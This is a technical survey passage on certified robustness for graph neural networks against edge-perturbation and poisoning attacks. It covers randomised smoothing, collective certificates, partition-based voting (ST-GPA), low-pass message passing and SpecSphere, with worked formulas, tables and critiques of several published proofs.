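A certified prediction holds against every attack within the budget, whereas a defence's measured accuracy can fall when someone finds a better attack. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are correct and provably stable. A certified GNN has to beat an MLP, which ignores edges, so its certified accuracy against structural attacks equals its clean accuracy at every budget.

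### Randomised smoothing

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, certify any GNN against evasion attacks without analysing its layers:

1. Make many random copies of the graph. In each copy, delete every existing edge with probability p₋ and insert every missing edge with probability p₊.
2. Run the GNN on each copy and take the majority vote for each node. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original GNN.
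3. Compute a lower confidence limit p for the probability that a random copy votes for the winning class.
4. Work out how low this probability could fall after an attack. If it stays above one half, the prediction cannot change.

The two probabilities differ because graphs have few edges. Flipping each pair of nodes in Cora-ML with 1% probability would give the average node about 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones.

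For step 4, suppose the attacker inserts r_a edges and deletes r_d. The noise treats all other node pairs the same before and after the attack, so only the changed pairs matter. Let q be the number of these pairs that the noise flips in a given copy of the original graph G. With G′ for the attacked graph, the copy's probabilities have the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{copy}\mid G)}{\Pr(\text{copy}\mid G')} = \left(\frac{p_+}{1-p_-}\right)^{q-r_d}\left(\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}\right)^{q-r_a}$$

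The copies therefore fall into only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph is. In the worst case, the winning class gets its votes from the copies that the attack makes rarest. Filling the groups in that order until they add up to p gives the lowest possible probability p′ after the attack. For attacks that only insert or only delete edges, it is

$$p' = p\left(\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}\right)^{r_a} \qquad\text{or}\qquad p' = 1-(1-p)\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_d}$$

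The first formula requires p to be at most (1 − p₊) to the power r_a, and the second requires 1 − p to be at most p₋ to the power r_d.

For example, with p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.0001, the average node in Cora-ML keeps 2.3 of its 5.7 neighbours and gains 0.3 random ones. The table shows p′ for two values of p.

| Edges changed | p = 0.90, inserted | p = 0.90, deleted | p = 0.99, inserted | p = 0.99, deleted |
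|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

With p = 0.90, the certificate covers three deletions but only one insertion. Raising p to 0.99 extends it to seven deletions but no more insertions. Defenders need more protection against insertions, since most attacks mainly insert edges. Setting p₋ to 0.9 would cover six insertions at p = 0.99, but the GNN would then receive only a tenth of the real edges. As p₋ approaches 1, the guarantee against insertions grows without limit, but the model approaches one whose predictions don't depend on the graph.

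### One budget for all nodes

A 5% budget on Cora allows 253 changes. If the certificates cover only a few changes each, checking the nodes one by one against this budget certifies none of them. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, point out that this count is too pessimistic for a global attack. It lets the attacker choose a different changed graph for every node, although all the predictions come from the same one. In symbols,

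$$\sum_i \min_{A'} \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction } i \text{ is unchanged}] \;\le\; \min_{A'} \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction } i \text{ is unchanged}]$$

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is what the defender wants to know.

Schuchardt and colleagues estimate it using the fact that a GNN with k layers sees only k hops. Suppose the attacker can only delete edges. Let Fᵢ be the set of edges that can influence node i, rᵢ the number of deletions its own certificate covers, and bₑ = 1 if the attacker deletes edge e. The number of predictions certain to survive is at least

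$$\min_{b}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{e\in F_i} b_e \le r_i\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e b_e \le \Delta$$

Allowing fractional values turns this into a linear program, which is faster to solve and can only make the result more cautious.

Suppose that 100 nodes each have a certificate for three deletions, and the attacker can delete 20 edges. No node's own certificate covers 20 deletions, so none is guaranteed to keep its prediction when considered alone. But changing a node's prediction takes at least four deletions among the edges that influence it. If no edge influences more than one of the nodes, at most five predictions can change, and at least 95 are certain to stay the same. If each edge influences ten nodes, at least 50 are still certain to stay the same.

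The gain is much harder to obtain for insertions. Fᵢ has to include every node pair that could influence node i on any graph the attacker can produce. An attacker who can join any two nodes can make a two-layer network depend on an edge anywhere in the graph, so locality no longer helps. Random insertions during smoothing cause the same problem, so p₊ has to be 0. The best-known result, an increase from 7 to 351 in the average number of certifiable changes on Citeseer, is for changes to node features, not edges.

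### Voting against poisoning

The certificates above assume the model's weights stay fixed. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) certifies the whole training process. Its method, ST-GPA, divides the edges into k groups and trains a separate GNN on each group, along with all the nodes, features and labels. The GNNs then vote on each node's class.

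A hash function assigns each edge to a group based only on the features of its two endpoints, which the attacker cannot change. An inserted or deleted edge therefore affects one group and at most one vote. Training has to be deterministic, so that the other GNNs come out exactly the same. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction survives any attack with at most

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

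changes, apart from a possible adjustment of one vote for ties. With 600 votes against 150, for example, r is 225. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than k/2 changes.

A strong guarantee thus needs many groups, but each group then has few edges. With 800 groups on Cora-ML, each GNN gets about ten of the graph's 7,981 edges. If the GNNs use only these edges, the vote is less accurate than an MLP once there are about 30 groups or more. Gosch and colleagues therefore train a first GNN on each group and add edges between nodes that it confidently predicts to be in the same class. They then train a second GNN on the enlarged graph, and its predictions count as the group's vote.

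The table shows the clean accuracy of ordinary models in the same setup (30% of nodes labelled) and the largest budget that 800 groups could certify.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | APPNP | 400 changes as a share of the edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% | 5.0% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% | 7.9% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% | 10.9% |
| Pubmed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% | 0.9% |

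The budgets are large enough to matter on the three small graphs, though only a node with a unanimous vote would reach them. With the added edges, the vote is about 76% accurate on clean data, whichever type of GNN is used. An MLP scores 74% on Cora-ML and 73% on Pubmed, the datasets used in the main experiments. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so it can be at most about two or three points higher than the MLP's accuracy. The vote's clean accuracy is around ten points lower than that of an undefended APPNP.

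Even this small lead over the plain MLP may not come from the graph. The added edges can outnumber the original ones by 20 to one, and they come from a model that was given almost no real edges, so they mostly encode information already in the features and labels. An MLP trained on its own confident predictions would be a fairer comparison.

Still, this improves on PGNNCert, a similar method from 2025 whose certified accuracy against structural attacks was below an MLP's on every graph that Gosch and colleagues tested. ST-GPA also needs homophily. On artificial graphs, it began to help when 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. Adding the edges takes too long on the arXiv graph.

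ST-GPA can also certify against an attacker who changes training labels. An MLP is not immune to such attacks, so it is no longer a trivial solution. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 66.5% with 5% of the labels changed and 36.2% with 10%, although the first figure varied by almost 18 points between runs.

For joint attacks on labels and edges, the method divides both into groups, and the budget counts label and edge changes together. On the small graphs, this limits the number of groups, k, to about ten, and almost no predictions are certified against even one changed label or edge. Pubmed has enough labels for 250 groups, so its predictions could be certified against up to 125 changes.

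### Low-pass message passing

Some filter-based models have their own guarantees. Like the stability bounds for filters, these limit how far the output can move, so they guarantee an unchanged prediction only if the winning class leads by more than that limit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Node Classification via Low-Pass Message Passing*, proposed such a model in 2020. It limits how strongly any neighbour can pull on a node. With hᵢ for node i's current representation and dᵢ for its number of neighbours including itself, the average becomes

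$$h_i + \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_j \beta_{ij}\,(h_j-h_i), \qquad \beta_{ij} = \frac{R}{\max(R,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert)}$$

where the length ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. Differences shorter than R pass unchanged, and the model shrinks longer ones to length R. This is low-pass only in a loose sense, because the weights depend on the features and no fixed function g(λ) describes them.

The theorem applies when the model's weights stay fixed and the attacker changes at most a share Δ of the edges at every node. For two layers whose weight matrices have norm 1, the log-probability of any class at any node then changes by at most 10RΔ/(1 + Δ).

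The proof covers edge insertions but not deletions. For example, if R = 1 and a node with value 0 has four neighbours, one with value 1 and three with value −1, the model's average is −2/5. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with value 1 changes the average to −3/4. This change of 0.35 exceeds the stated one-layer limit of 2Δ/(1 + Δ), which is 0.33 here. The proof also omits the change in a node's own representation from the previous layer. Correcting both mistakes gives a limit of 12RΔ for two layers.

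A prediction is then safe if the winning class is more than e^(12RΔ) times as likely as the runner-up. At the default R = 1 and Δ = 5%, this factor is only 1.8. But the average node on Cora has four neighbours, and changing one edge of such a node gives Δ = 20% and a factor of 11. Two changes, the average number per attacked node in the main experiments, require a factor of about 120.

Scaling up the weights does not help, because it raises the limit along with the scores. If each node's features add up to 1, as is common, no prediction can be certified at R = 1 once Δ reaches 10%. Below that, the attacker is not allowed to change the edges of any node with fewer than ten neighbours, so the theorem guarantees little on Cora. A smaller R gives a stronger guarantee but makes the model rely less on the graph. Under RL-S2V, an evasion attack based on reinforcement learning, accuracy on Cora was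 66.2% with R = 1 and 58.1% with R = 0.1, compared with 51.1% for a GCN.

Wang and colleagues tested the limit with random changes of up to 6% on artificial graphs where nodes have 100 neighbours on average. Random changes are a poor test of a worst-case limit, and on such dense graphs a small Δ still allows several changes per node.

### SpecSphere

Choi, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness*, combine two networks in their model, SpecSphere. The first applies polynomial filters and is trained against edge changes. The second averages over neighbours with learned weights and is trained against feature changes. A learned gate mixes their outputs separately for each node.

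If an attacker changes p edges and leaves the features alone, the theorem limits the change in any output score to

$$(1+L_{\text{gate}})\,B\,\sqrt{2p}$$

where L_gate measures how sensitive the gate is and B adds up the sensitivities of the two networks. Choi and colleagues conclude that a prediction is safe if this is smaller than its margin. If the margin is the lead over the runner-up, it must be at least twice as large, because one score can fall while the other rises.

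A more serious problem is that the proof bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs on the clean graph by a quantity that goes to zero as the attack shrinks. The two networks would then always have to agree, and the gate would have nothing to choose between. The proof also drops squared terms on the assumption that attack budgets are small, but the training attacks change 10% of the edges.

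Even if the theorem held, it could not certify any prediction. Under the paper's limit for feature changes, setting all the features to zero moves each score by at most B. The model has no constant terms, so every score is then zero, and the original scores must lie between −B and B. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 2B. Under the theorem, a single changed edge could move each score by as much as √2·B, so certifying a prediction would require a lead of more than 2.8B.

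The paper reports accuracy under attack but no certified accuracies. For example, its defended model reaches 75.0% accuracy on Cora under Metattack with a 5% budget, compared with 56.3% for an undefended GCN. Huang and colleagues measured 76.6% for an undefended GCN at the same budget, though with more training labels.
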